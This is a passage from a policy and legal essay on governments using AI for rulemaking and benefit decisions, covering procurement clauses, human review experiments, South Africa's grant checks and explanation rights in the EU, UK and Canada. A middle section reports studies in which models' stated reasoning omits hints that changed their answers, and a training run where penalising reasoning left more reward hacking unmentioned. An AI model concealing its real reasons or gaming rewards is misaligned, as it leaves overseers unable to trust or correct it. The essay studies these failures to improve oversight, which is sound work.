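Reviewing comments may fail this test too. Suppose an agency receives 20,000 comments and its model marks 300 as significant. Staff read a random 500 of the other 19,700 and find no significant ones. If 0.6% of those 19,700 comments were significant, the sample would still have a 5% chance of containing none (0.994^500), so as many as 118 significant comments could have gone unread. Many would probably repeat each other, but an agency can lose in court for failing to answer a single important objection. Ascher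 suggests also running the model on old rulemakings and comparing its summaries with what staff concluded at the time, which would at least show how often it misses things.

The usual reply is that people will still do the important work. DOGE's former general counsel has written that agencies need human lawyers and policy experts "to do substantial work" after the AI has finished, and the Environmental Protection Agency says the same about its plans for sorting comments. Ascher and Lewis accept that substantial human work would change their analysis. They describe a case in which people rubber-stamp the AI's output because it brings out the legal principles, and concede that it may be unrealistic.

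The reply has merit, but careful checking would eliminate most of the time savings DOGE promised, which it put at 93% of working hours. If Gemini drafts a rule in 20 minutes and a lawyer needs two weeks to check it, the number of lawyers determines how many rules the department can responsibly issue. Ascher proposes explicitly limiting the text agencies generate to what their staff can evaluate. Reviewers should also see the prompts, because models tend to produce answers that match the asker's views. Reviewers may also defer to the model, and experiments have measured how often they do.

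### What an agency can demand from a supplier

Goodwin and Salem trace part of the problem to how agencies buy AI. Most purchases fall under Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rulebook. Part 12 covers commercial products and goes back to a 1994 law meant to let agencies buy as quickly as businesses do. An agency must first look for a suitable commercial product and buy it if one exists. The agency gets the same terms as other customers unless the supplier chooses to offer more. Ordinary customers don't receive a model's weights, training data or audit logs, so the government cannot insist on them.

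The Biden and Trump administrations both issued memos on what agencies should look for when they buy AI, but the memos do not bind suppliers. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, tried to bind them through a standard contract clause, drafted in *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). According to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026), the clause would have imposed duties on data use, performance and change management, and would have overridden suppliers' licence terms.

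Suppliers objected that GSA's proposed AI contract clause threatened their intellectual property, ignored established contracting practice and was too vague to comply with. GSA postponed the clause and extended the comment period (GovWin IQ, *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh*, 2026). A second draft in June covered only language models that process government data (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026). It also exempted trade secrets from the duty to provide documentation (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026).

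Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still had major objections to the revised clause in August, including that it might exclude open-source AI, according to Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. They also disliked a requirement to follow "unbiased AI principles", which came from an executive order against "woke" AI. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the clause.

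GSA issued the final version of the clause at the end of September and made it mandatory for new contracts from 19 October. It included changes that industry groups had requested, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026). Formal rulemaking has not yet followed. The clause drops most of the "unbiased AI principles", but *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) reports that suppliers must still document their testing against those principles on request. Civil-society groups worry about the government's right to check models for "unsolicited ideological content", a term the clause does not define.

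Some of the final terms of the GSA's AI contract clause would help an agency defend a rule. The government may run its own automated tests of a model's truthfulness, bias and safety, and may stop using the model at any time (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The clause also overrides a supplier's conflicting terms of service (the law firm Wiley, 2026, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*). *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends the clause as a starting point for private buyers because it combines notice of model changes, access to the successor model and tests that the buyer runs.

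A supplier has seven days to report a material change that makes outputs more biased, less safe or less accurate. But it might not have to report a new version that drafts just as well but applies a different standard for what counts as a burden on business, because that might not qualify as a deterioration. Contracts signed before the clause took effect include it only if a contracting officer adds it.

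Goodwin and Salem would rather have agencies buy AI for rulemaking under Part 15, which takes longer but lets them negotiate terms on training data and audits. They argue that a model trained on racist or sexist material may bring improper factors into a rule without anyone noticing, which is a fair reason to test it for bias. But training data would be of little use to someone who wants to know why a particular provision is in a rule, because there is far too much text for anyone to trace one sentence back through it. The agency's own prompts and drafts would reveal more, and it can keep those without the supplier's permission.

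Members of the public can also ask agencies how they used AI. Ascher's *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking* describes a comment on a proposed rule about federal employment, in which Governing for Impact asked whether the agency had used AI and, if so, which product and prompts it used, what the output was, and how staff had checked it. The law may not require agencies to disclose every use of AI, but Ascher expects that they at least have to give a reasoned answer to such a comment.

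### One rule from prompt to final text

A hypothetical example shows how much a reviewer could learn from such records. Bus companies must inspect their emergency exits every 30 days, and an agency's leaders want to relax this requirement. An official gives a language model the statute and a file of inspection results, and tells it to draft a proposal for inspections every 90 days, "which is all the statute requires".

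The draft contains the 90-day interval. It also includes an exemption nobody had asked for, covering companies with fewer than ten buses, with the explanation that inspections cost small companies more per bus. The official thinks the explanation sounds reasonable and leaves the exemption in.

The agency publishes the proposal and receives 20,000 comments. In one, a mechanic writes that small companies run older buses whose exits jam more often. The model files it under "general safety concerns" with 3,000 others. It then drafts the final rule, including a reply that the agency has considered safety and found no evidence of added risk. A senior official signs the rule, and a passengers' group sues over the exemption.

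| Stage | What a reviewer can reconstruct | What a reviewer cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | That officials chose 90 days and told the model what the statute requires, if the agency kept the prompt | Either of these, if it did not |
| Source files | Which documents the official supplied | What the model drew from its training |
| First draft | That the exemption first appeared here | Why it says ten buses and not five or twenty |
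| Staff review | Who left the exemption in, and when | Whether that person weighed it, unless they wrote down why |
| Comments | What the mechanic wrote, and how the model classified it | Whether any official read it, unless someone recorded that |
| Final rule | Whether the stated reasons fit the evidence | Whether anyone held those reasons before the model wrote them |

A reviewer who wants to know why a draft rule exempts companies with fewer than ten buses can run the same instruction again. Suppose 13 of 20 new drafts contain no exemption, five exempt companies with fewer than ten buses and two set the limit at 25. This would show that the exemption was partly due to chance, but it would not explain why the limit was ten. The reviewer cannot run this test if the supplier has withdrawn that version of the model. Asking the model to explain the limit would not settle the matter either,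 because staff might be unable to confirm the answer, as Jones and Ünel point out.

A human drafter might have picked ten because it is a round number, or copied it from a trade association's letter. Dooling acknowledges that the public rarely learns how such choices are made. But the drafter's manager could have asked, and might have removed the exemption if the answer was poor.

The passengers' group might win without knowing that the agency used AI. If the inspection file shows that exits on small companies' buses fail more often, the agency's reply about safety contradicts its own evidence, which is a ground for striking down a rule under *State Farm*. If the file supports the exemption, the rule will probably survive, even though no official decided that the limit should be ten.

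The agency could have avoided this by saving the prompts, the drafts and the exact model version, and by requiring an official to write a reason for every provision that was not in the instruction. The official would have had to look up how often small companies' exits fail, and remove the exemption if the figures did not support it. At HUD, DOGE's spreadsheet required written reasons only from staff who disagreed with the model.

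## Experiments on stated reasons and human review

An agency that uses a language model usually relies on two safeguards, asking the model for its reasons and having an official check the output. Researchers have tested both, often by planting something in the material and recording whether the model mentions it or the official notices it.

### How a planted hint tests an explanation

Many recent language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the text looks like a record of how they reached the answer. It is a faithful explanation only if it includes what led the model to that answer. Readers can't determine this by reading more closely, because a false reason can be as fluent and sensible as a true one.

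In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used planted hints to test whether a model's stated reasoning was faithful. They asked a model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer C. If the model switched to C, the hint had probably caused the switch, and faithful reasoning would include the hint.

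faithfulness rate = switches where the reasoning mentions the hint / all switches to the hinted answer

An agency could run this test on its own files. Suppose it gives a model 500 benefit applications, first as they are and then with an added line saying the head of department expects a refusal. Forty grants turn into refusals, and the model mentions the line in its stated reasons for ten of them, a rate of 25%. Some of the forty might have changed anyway, since a language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so the agency should also run the unaltered files a second time. If eight grants turn into refusals without the added line, the line probably caused only about 32 of the forty changes, and the rate is closer to 31%.

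*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues found average faithfulness rates of 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. When the hint was an answer obtained through unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for DeepSeek. Unfaithful explanations also tended to be longer than faithful ones, so officials should not treat detail as a sign of honesty.

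### Newer models and their letters

Both of those models are now old. Young repeated the test with 12 openly available models, 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and another language model classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of those cases. Young also searched the reasoning and the final answers for words connected with the hint, such as "professor". The table gives the results for six of the models.

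| Model | Reasoning acknowledges the hint (AI judge) | Hint words in the reasoning | Hint words in the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1% | 93.8% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 59.5% | 29.8% |

The last column matters most to a citizen, who receives the final answer in a letter and never sees the reasoning. Averaged over all 12 models, hint words appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning and 28.6% of the answers. A word search is a crude measure, but that doesn't explain a gap this large. If the supplier makes the reasoning available, an agency that files only the letter discards the better evidence.

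DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in the first test and 74.8% in the second. Young explains that the newer hints were more explicit, the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model itself may have changed. Even on identical answers, a different way of judging raised Qwen3.5-27B's score from 68.3% to 98.9%. A minimum faithfulness rate would make little sense unless the regulator also specified the test. An agency also can't rely on buying a bigger model to get a higher rate, because size hardly predicted the rate. Two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

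The rate at which hints were acknowledged in the reasoning varied widely by type. It was 79.4% for an answer from unauthorised access, 53.9% for an expert's opinion, and 35.5% for a claim that the model had given the same answer before. This is a problem for public bodies because their files are full of earlier decisions and colleagues' opinions, which resemble the hints acknowledged less often.

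Tests without hints find much lower rates of unfaithful reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions, such as a model answering "yes" both when asked whether one thing is larger than another and when asked the reverse, with a plausible argument each time. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. In hint tests, the same Claude model failed to mention three-quarters of the hints that had changed its answers. These results are compatible because a hint test counts only cases in which a hint changed the answer, while the contradiction test counts every pair of questions.

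Researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in 2025 that written reasoning can be very informative even so. If a model can use a hint only by working through several steps, those steps usually appear in the text. Adopting a professor's opinion requires no such steps. This seems right, and it suggests that written reasoning reveals long calculations fairly well but simple influences poorly. Unfortunately, simple influences are the ones that matter in discrimination law, since a model can also respond to a foreign surname or a colleague's dismissive note without any calculation.

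### Google's accidental penalty

Training can make stated reasons less reliable. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a good score without doing the task, for instance by writing software that passes its tests but doesn't work.

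Google analysed a small training run, not part of any product, to estimate the effect of such a penalty (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). Words associated with hacking became 61% rarer in the reasoning, while features of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the grading process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

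If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, every 100 hacks at the start would become 126 by the end, and the number of silent ones would rise from 11 to 46. Someone monitoring the run by searching for suspicious words would have reported an improvement.

Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The episode was one small run with one kind of misconduct, so the exact figures may not apply to other models.

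### What a duty to give reasons can still catch

A rule that merely requires reasons has a similar weakness. If an agency rejects every draft letter that mentions an applicant's nationality, its letters will soon stop mentioning nationality, but the agency won't know whether nationality still affects the decisions. Agencies mostly edit letters and do not train the models, so the rule would not itself train a model to omit nationality, but it would remove the evidence from the letters.

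Stated reasons are still useful when the law fixes the criteria, because an official can check them against the statute and the file. They are less useful when the decision is discretionary. An inspector who can visit only 20 of 400 restaurants could find a respectable reason for visiting almost any of them, and a model that had actually chosen by the owner's surname could produce one too.

Changing the facts is a better check than asking the model again. If the stated reason for choosing a restaurant is an old complaint about its kitchen, the agency can delete the complaint from the file and rerun the model. If the restaurant stays on the list, the complaint was not decisive. The agency can then restore the complaint and change only the owner's surname. Journalists tested Rotterdam's fraud model this way, and the method works without access to the model's internals or its reasoning. The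 restaurant owner can't run the test, but an ombudsman or a court's expert could if the agency has kept the same version of the model.

Zerilli and colleagues pointed out that human officials also give sincere reasons that are false. But a model is easier to check in one respect, because it can decide the same case again with one fact changed and no memory of the first time, which no official can do.

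### Experiments with human reviewers

Policymakers often fear automation bias, in which people follow a computer even when other evidence contradicts it. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for it in three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023. Participants read a prediction about teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence, then made a decision about those teachers. Some were told that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had.

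 The researchers themselves supplied both labels, so only the supposed source differed.

Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the human expert in either the first experiment (605 participants) or the second (904). The second experiment also varied the teachers' ethnic background, and participants followed a prediction of poor performance more readily when the teacher came from a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert made no significant difference.

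The third experiment used 1,345 civil servants. They showed no automation bias either, and this time ethnicity made no difference. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect this was because the recent Dutch childcare benefits scandal had made officials unusually alert to the danger of discriminatory algorithms. The scandal had revealed that the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly with the help of such an algorithm. If so, the effect might fade as memory of the scandal does. The finding is also limited because people who trust an algorithm no more than an expert may still trust both too much, and because a single imaginary decision in a survey differs from reviewing hundreds of files in a week.

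In *‘Just like I thought’*, a 2023 experiment with a mock predictive policing system, Dutch police officers also trusted and followed recommendations that matched their intuitive professional judgement. Explaining the recommendations did not affect their trust. Such officers will probably fail to question a recommendation that confirms a prejudice, though they may well catch one that looks odd.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger test of whether reviewers stop discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, combined an experiment with interviews and workshops. About 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from one of two AI systems, one that discriminated and one that the researchers had programmed to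 be fair.

Gaudeul and colleagues report that participants followed the system's advice in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased. Their review did not prevent discrimination by the biased system. The fair system reduced gender bias in decisions, although participants' own prejudices still affected the outcome. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The participants were bank and personnel staff, not civil servants, so an official with a legal duty to treat people equally might behave better. Still, the experiment suggests that fixing the system did more good than adding a reviewer.

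### Why counting overrulings is not enough

The participants in Italy and Germany overruled the AI in 45% of cases, but they overruled the biased system no more often than the fair one.

The overrule rate provides little information. In a hypothetical example, two offices each receive 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and each overrules 50.

| | Wrong recommendations overruled | Right recommendations overruled | Wrong decisions after review |
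|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| First office | 45 | 5 | 10 |
| Second office | 3 | 47 | 94 |

Both offices could report that staff had overruled 5% of recommendations. The first removed most of the mistakes, and the second nearly doubled them.

An agency can test whether its officials catch errors by planting some, much as researchers plant hints. Airports already do this by inserting images of weapons into the X-ray pictures that security staff examine. A benefits agency could mix 40 deliberately wrong recommendations into the queue, count how many its officials catch, and stop any they miss before they take effect. It would also need to check a sample of the recommendations that officials overruled, because an official who rejects everything would catch all 40.

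Much of the evidence from government on language models concerns speed. In a trial that Britain's Government Digital Service reported in 2025, 20,000 officials used Microsoft's Copilot and said it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. Users can estimate time saved in this way, but their reports won't include mistakes they didn't notice.

Research on the general public raises some concern about human review. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an overview of the psychology, reports that people struggle to tell accurate AI output from inaccurate output, especially as systems improve, and rely on AI too much in some cases and too little in others. Practice may not help. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Language models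 may be even harder to review than the systems in these experiments because they give an argument along with a recommendation.

### When reviewers do catch mistakes

Some of the best evidence in favour of human review comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score when answering calls about suspected child abuse. For a time, a technical fault gave some families the wrong score. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, although nobody had told them which scores were faulty. This was true even where overruling the score required a supervisor's approval.

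Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) later studied four years of decisions at the same office. Following the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% disparity in investigation rates between Black and white children, and the staff's decisions reduced it to 9%. In interviews, staff said they looked at a family's whole situation and adjusted for things the algorithm handled badly.

These workers had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's history, so they could check the score against other information. They were also experienced and had the authority to disagree with the score. A reviewer at a US agency who gets 12 minutes with an AI-generated proposal has much less information to check it against.

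Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Working together tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task and to hurt when the AI was better. An agency that buys a system because it outperforms its staff should therefore not expect staff review to improve every decision. Review may still be useful in cases where staff have information the system lacks.

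### Green's case against review requirements

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require. He also argues that promising human review makes an agency's use of a flawed algorithm look acceptable, and that when something goes wrong, the blame can fall on the official who approved the output instead of the people who chose the system.

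The Houston school district used this kind of defence when it argued that a hearing officer could disregard a teacher's secret score. The judge did not believe it, but a less sceptical judge might have.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and to show evidence that its proposed form of human review works. The public would then have a say on whether to adopt the algorithm. He does not want to remove the people and keep the algorithms. The Parliament Magazine's contributors want something similar in the EU's AI Act, which would mean testing human oversight.

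The first objection is well supported, though Allegheny County is an exception that Green's proposal could accommodate. The second is harder to test because it concerns what agencies would have done without the reassurance. Requiring proof only for the new system also has a drawback, since a city that drops the system goes back to officials who may be biased too, as Amsterdam's were.

### South Africa's automated grant checks

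South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant has put review under far greater strain than any experiment. It pays R370 a month, about $23, to adults who cannot support themselves. About 8 million people receive it, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). People apply online. The social security agency, SASSA, then looks for their names in government databases, such as those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid, and asks banks how much money reached their accounts. More than R624 in a month disqualifies them.

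In April 2022, the government began accepting applications only online, cut the income threshold from R595 to R350, and gave the bank check priority when it conflicted with the databases. Approvals fell from 10.9 million in March to 5.6 million in April. The lower threshold must account for some of that drop. After a lawsuit, the government raised the threshold to R624.

Two campaign groups, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, challenged the system in the High Court in Pretoria. In January 2025, the court declared both automated checks unconstitutional and invalid (Twala, 2025).

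- **Databases.** Both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable, because people stayed on them after they were no longer active. The government expected applicants to get the records corrected. Judge Twala called this absurd, since the databases belong to the government.
- **Bank accounts.** The check treated every deposit as income. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) gives the examples of a temporary loan and money received on someone else's behalf. The court held that income means regular money from work, business or investments, so the check had been applying a different criterion from the lawful one.

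None of this required machine learning or involved a black box. An official with one applicant's bank statement could have spotted the mistake.

Rejected applicants could appeal to an independent tribunal, but the regulations barred them from submitting evidence they had not already given SASSA, and the online form had no room for anything extra. For example, an applicant whose cousin had borrowed her account could not send a letter explaining the deposit. The government conceded in court that the process was too narrow. The judge fixed the regulation by deleting the word "not" from the sentence that said applicants may not submit new evidence.

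The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the campaigners' lawyer, Jason Brickhill, said there were a million appeals a month, 99% of them failed, and database errors might wrongly exclude as many as 33% of applicants. These are one side's figures, and no court has confirmed them. But if even one in ten appellants had a good case, a working tribunal would have upheld ten times as many appeals.

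Careful review is also hard to imagine at this scale. If 100 people each worked 1,800 hours in a year to review a total of 12 million appeals, they would have 54 seconds for each one.

The government defended the checks mainly on grounds of scale. Its lawyers said that the online system reaches 15 million people a month, which staff could never do by hand. They also said that the checks prevent fraud, that payments would stop if the court ordered a redesign, and that rejected applicants learn the reason and can have the relevant database corrected. The High Court had agreed that a grant this large needs protection against fraud, so long as the protection is fair. The system's scale is a good reason not to vet every application by hand, but a much weaker one for preventing rejected applicants from sending in a bank statement.

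The Global Center on AI Governance, which joined the case as an outside adviser to the court, argued that an online rejection without an explanation is not enough, and that people who depend on a grant to survive are entitled to individual reasons they can understand.

By 25 November 2026 the court had not ruled, and Damons reports that the government was holding back a permanent income-support policy until it did. The Institute for Economic Justice says the Treasury has meanwhile pressed SASSA to extend the same kind of checks to grants for children, disabled people and the elderly.

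## Legal duties to explain an automated decision

A rejected applicant for South Africa's grant learns which check she failed, but not how that check works. Under the rules in the EU, the UK and Canada, she would learn more. How much more depends largely on whether an official took part in the decision and, in the EU, on when the agency introduced its system.

### A €10 phone contract

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Lawyers argued for years about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. The GDPR's binding articles do not use the word "explanation", and in 2017 Sandra Wachter and colleagues concluded that no such right existed. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that the GDPR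 does give people this right.

The case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically rated her a poor risk. When she asked how it had reached that rating, the agency said it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic facts about her. The score it showed her indicated very good credit, which was inconsistent with the refusal.

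An Austrian court found in 2019 that the agency had not explained enough, but Vienna's city authorities declined to enforce the ruling. A second court appointed an expert to work out what the customer needed. The expert's list included the formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges within which different people get the same value. To check any of this, she would also need the scores that the same rule had produced over twelve months.

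The Court of Justice of the European Union set a different standard, under which the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, briefly and in plain language, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used. A complex formula or a description of every step does not meet this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible enough to help her contest the decision. The agency must give an explanation even when the procedure is complex. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. They also held that the agency must explain any difference between the score it showed her and the one used in the decision.

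Austrian law had generally let companies refuse access that would reveal a trade secret. The judges ruled out such a blanket exception. A company that withholds information to protect a trade secret or other people's data must give it to the regulator or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. Under this rule, a judge in Houston would at least have seen SAS's formula. The teachers might still have had to trust the judge's check of the formula, and judges need help with such checks, as the Vienna court did.

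The GDPR right to an explanation covers only decisions that a system makes alone and that have serious effects. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice extended the right's reach by holding that a score can itself be the automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. This reasoning may extend to a welfare office whose officials nearly always follow a score, although in the SCHUFA case the score came from a separate company, not the lender.

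### Three articles of the AI Act

Most of the AI Act's transparency rules help the agency that uses a system more than the person it scores. Article 13 requires the developer of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the agency to interpret its output, and to supply clear and complete instructions. The instructions cover the system's accuracy, its limitations and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. They do not have to include the rules a model has learned, so a black-box model can comply.

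Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design a system so that the officials overseeing it can understand its capacities and limitations, notice when it malfunctions and stay aware that people tend to rely on it too much. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, examines how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for this tendency between developers and users. A developer can put a warning in the manual, but the agency decides how many files each official gets in an hour. In 2026 the EU also softened the duty to train staff. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, agencies must now support their employees' "AI literacy" but no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it.

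Only Article 86 addresses the person affected. According to the text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, that person can ask the agency for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right still applies when an official makes the decision based on the system's output, whereas under the GDPR an official's involvement can remove it.

Article 86 does not cover AI in critical infrastructure, and EU or national law can add further exemptions. It also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so the GDPR would normally govern a fully automated refusal. The duty to explain the "main elements" of a decision is also vague. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer federation BEUC, argues that an explanation must enable people to challenge a decision effectively,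 but Article 86 does not include this requirement.

### The postponed dates

Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed Articles 13 and 14 to 2 December 2027 for benefit systems, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives systems launched before the new date longer. They come under the Act only when their design changes significantly, but those used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An agency that launches a scoring system in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design therefore has until August 2030 to comply. If it waited until January 2028 to launch, it would have to comply immediately.

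Under the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, Article 86 is not postponed, so it applies from the general starting date of 2 August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. The extra time for older systems also covers the whole Act, not just the postponed articles. A claimant who invokes Article 86 today may therefore be told that it has no practical effect yet, and someone scored by an older system might have to wait until 2030. The amended text does not resolve either point.

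### The British gap

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed a general restriction on fully automated decisions and introduced safeguards instead. Since 5 February 2026, Article 22C of the UK GDPR has entitled people to receive information about a significant, fully automated decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The CJEU's 2025 ruling does not bind British courts, though they may take it into account.

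The safeguards do not apply if a person was meaningfully involved, even if AI strongly influenced the outcome. A signature alone would not count as meaningful involvement. It is harder to say whether spending five minutes on the file would count if the official almost always follows the AI's score.

Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that an older duty fills this gap. It requires an official to ask the right question and then gather the information needed to answer it. The duty comes from *Tameside*, a 1976 case about a council that had decided at short notice to keep its grammar schools. The education secretary ordered the council to abolish them as planned, because he doubted it could select pupils in time when teachers were threatening not to cooperate. Lord Diplock concluded that the education secretary had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether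 the council could select pupils without the teachers' help.

For AI-assisted decisions, Huq would extend this inquiry beyond the facts of the case to whether the system is suitable and reliable. The more an official relies on a score, the more they would need to know about it. An agency that bought a secret formula and never audited it, as Houston did, would struggle to show that it had inquired enough.

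The argument is persuasive, but the test is easy for agencies to pass. In a case about where to rebury Richard III, judges held that they would intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries it made, and that an inquiry can be sensible without being compulsory. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is strict enough for AI, while Huq thinks it can adapt, because information about a system matters more as officials rely on it more. Even if it does adapt, *Tameside* requires officials to gather information but not to share it with the claimant. She may have to bring a court claim, normally within three months, to learn what the official knew.

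### Canada's impact levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board issued in 2019, applies to federal departments. It covers systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them, so it has no gap like the British one. Before using a system, a department fills in a scored questionnaire about its likely effects and publishes the result. The score puts the system in one of four impact levels, which determine what the department owes people. The original version set these requirements:

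| Level | Likely effect | Explanation | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, and brief | A general account of common results, such as a web page of questions and answers | The system may |
| II | Moderate and short-term | On request, after a refusal | The system may |
| III | High and hard to reverse | With every refusal | A person |
| IV | Very high and irreversible | With every refusal | A person |

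The levels determine who receives an explanation and when, more than how detailed it is. In 2023 the Treasury Board specified the contents of an explanation, including the system's role, the data and criteria it used, and the main factors behind the decision. Departments must also keep the right to inspect and test a supplier's software for an audit or a court case.

The department scores its own system, so if it understates the system's impact in the questionnaire, claimants could have to ask for an explanation instead of receiving one automatically. The directive is also government policy, not a statute, and a claimant may be unable to sue over a breach of it alone.

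### One refused claim under four sets of rules

Suppose a city replaces its rent-grant formula with a random forest of 300 trees that also counts how many addresses an applicant has had in three years. A tenant earns €1,550, has one child, pays €500 in rent and has had three addresses in that time. She qualifies by law because her income is below the €1,600 ceiling for one child and her rent is above 30% of her income. Only 141 of the 300 trees output "grant", so the city refuses her.

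The table assumes that every postponed rule is in force.

| Rules | The tenant learns | The official learns | An auditor can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Which facts the forest used and how, if no official really decided | Nothing extra | All the information the data protection regulator needs, including secrets |
| AI Act | The forest's role and the main elements of the decision, even if an official decided | How accurate the forest is and where it is weak | Technical documentation and test data |
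| UK | Information about the decision, if no official was meaningfully involved | Whether the forest is suitable and reliable, if courts accept Huq's argument | In court, what the official had asked about it |
| Canada | The forest's role, data and criteria, and the main factors | What the department's training and documentation cover | The published questionnaire and the software |

The city does not have to send the tenant the forest's 15,000 questions. It might instead send her a letter saying that its system used her income, household, rent and housing history, and that her income counted most against her. That could be a fair summary and might satisfy Article 86, but she would not learn from it that the forest is refusing people who meet the legal conditions.

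The official would know the forest's error rate, but would not know it was wrong about this tenant without applying the statute themselves. That would take a minute and make the forest unnecessary for simple cases.

An auditor has the best chance of finding the fault but must look for it. The 2026 amendments clarified that equality bodies and similar authorities must ask the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the AI Act, for documents. According to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*, public bodies must also assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it, and update the assessment when circumstances change.

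### Counterfactual explanations

The CJEU suggested explaining how different data would have changed the result, which is known as a counterfactual explanation. Wachter and colleagues proposed this in 2017 to explain a decision without opening the black box. To produce one, the city runs the forest on altered versions of the tenant's file, much as the journalists did with Rotterdam's model.

| Change to the tenant's file | Trees for a grant | Result |
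|---|---|---|
| None | 141 | Refusal |
| Income €1,490 instead of €1,550 | 151 | Grant |
| Rent €535 instead of €500 | 153 | Grant |
| One address instead of three | 162 | Grant |

A letter telling the applicant that she would have received the grant with an income of €1,490 is far more useful than one saying that her income counted against her. She can compare that figure with the published ceiling of €1,600 and see that something is wrong. Unlike LIME's approximation, the statement is also true of the forest itself.

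All three changes are true, however, and the city chooses which to report. The usual method is to pick the smallest one, after dividing each change by a typical difference between applicants so that euros and addresses become comparable. If incomes typically differ by €300, rents by €150 and addresses by one, the distances are:

- income: 60 / 300 = 0.20
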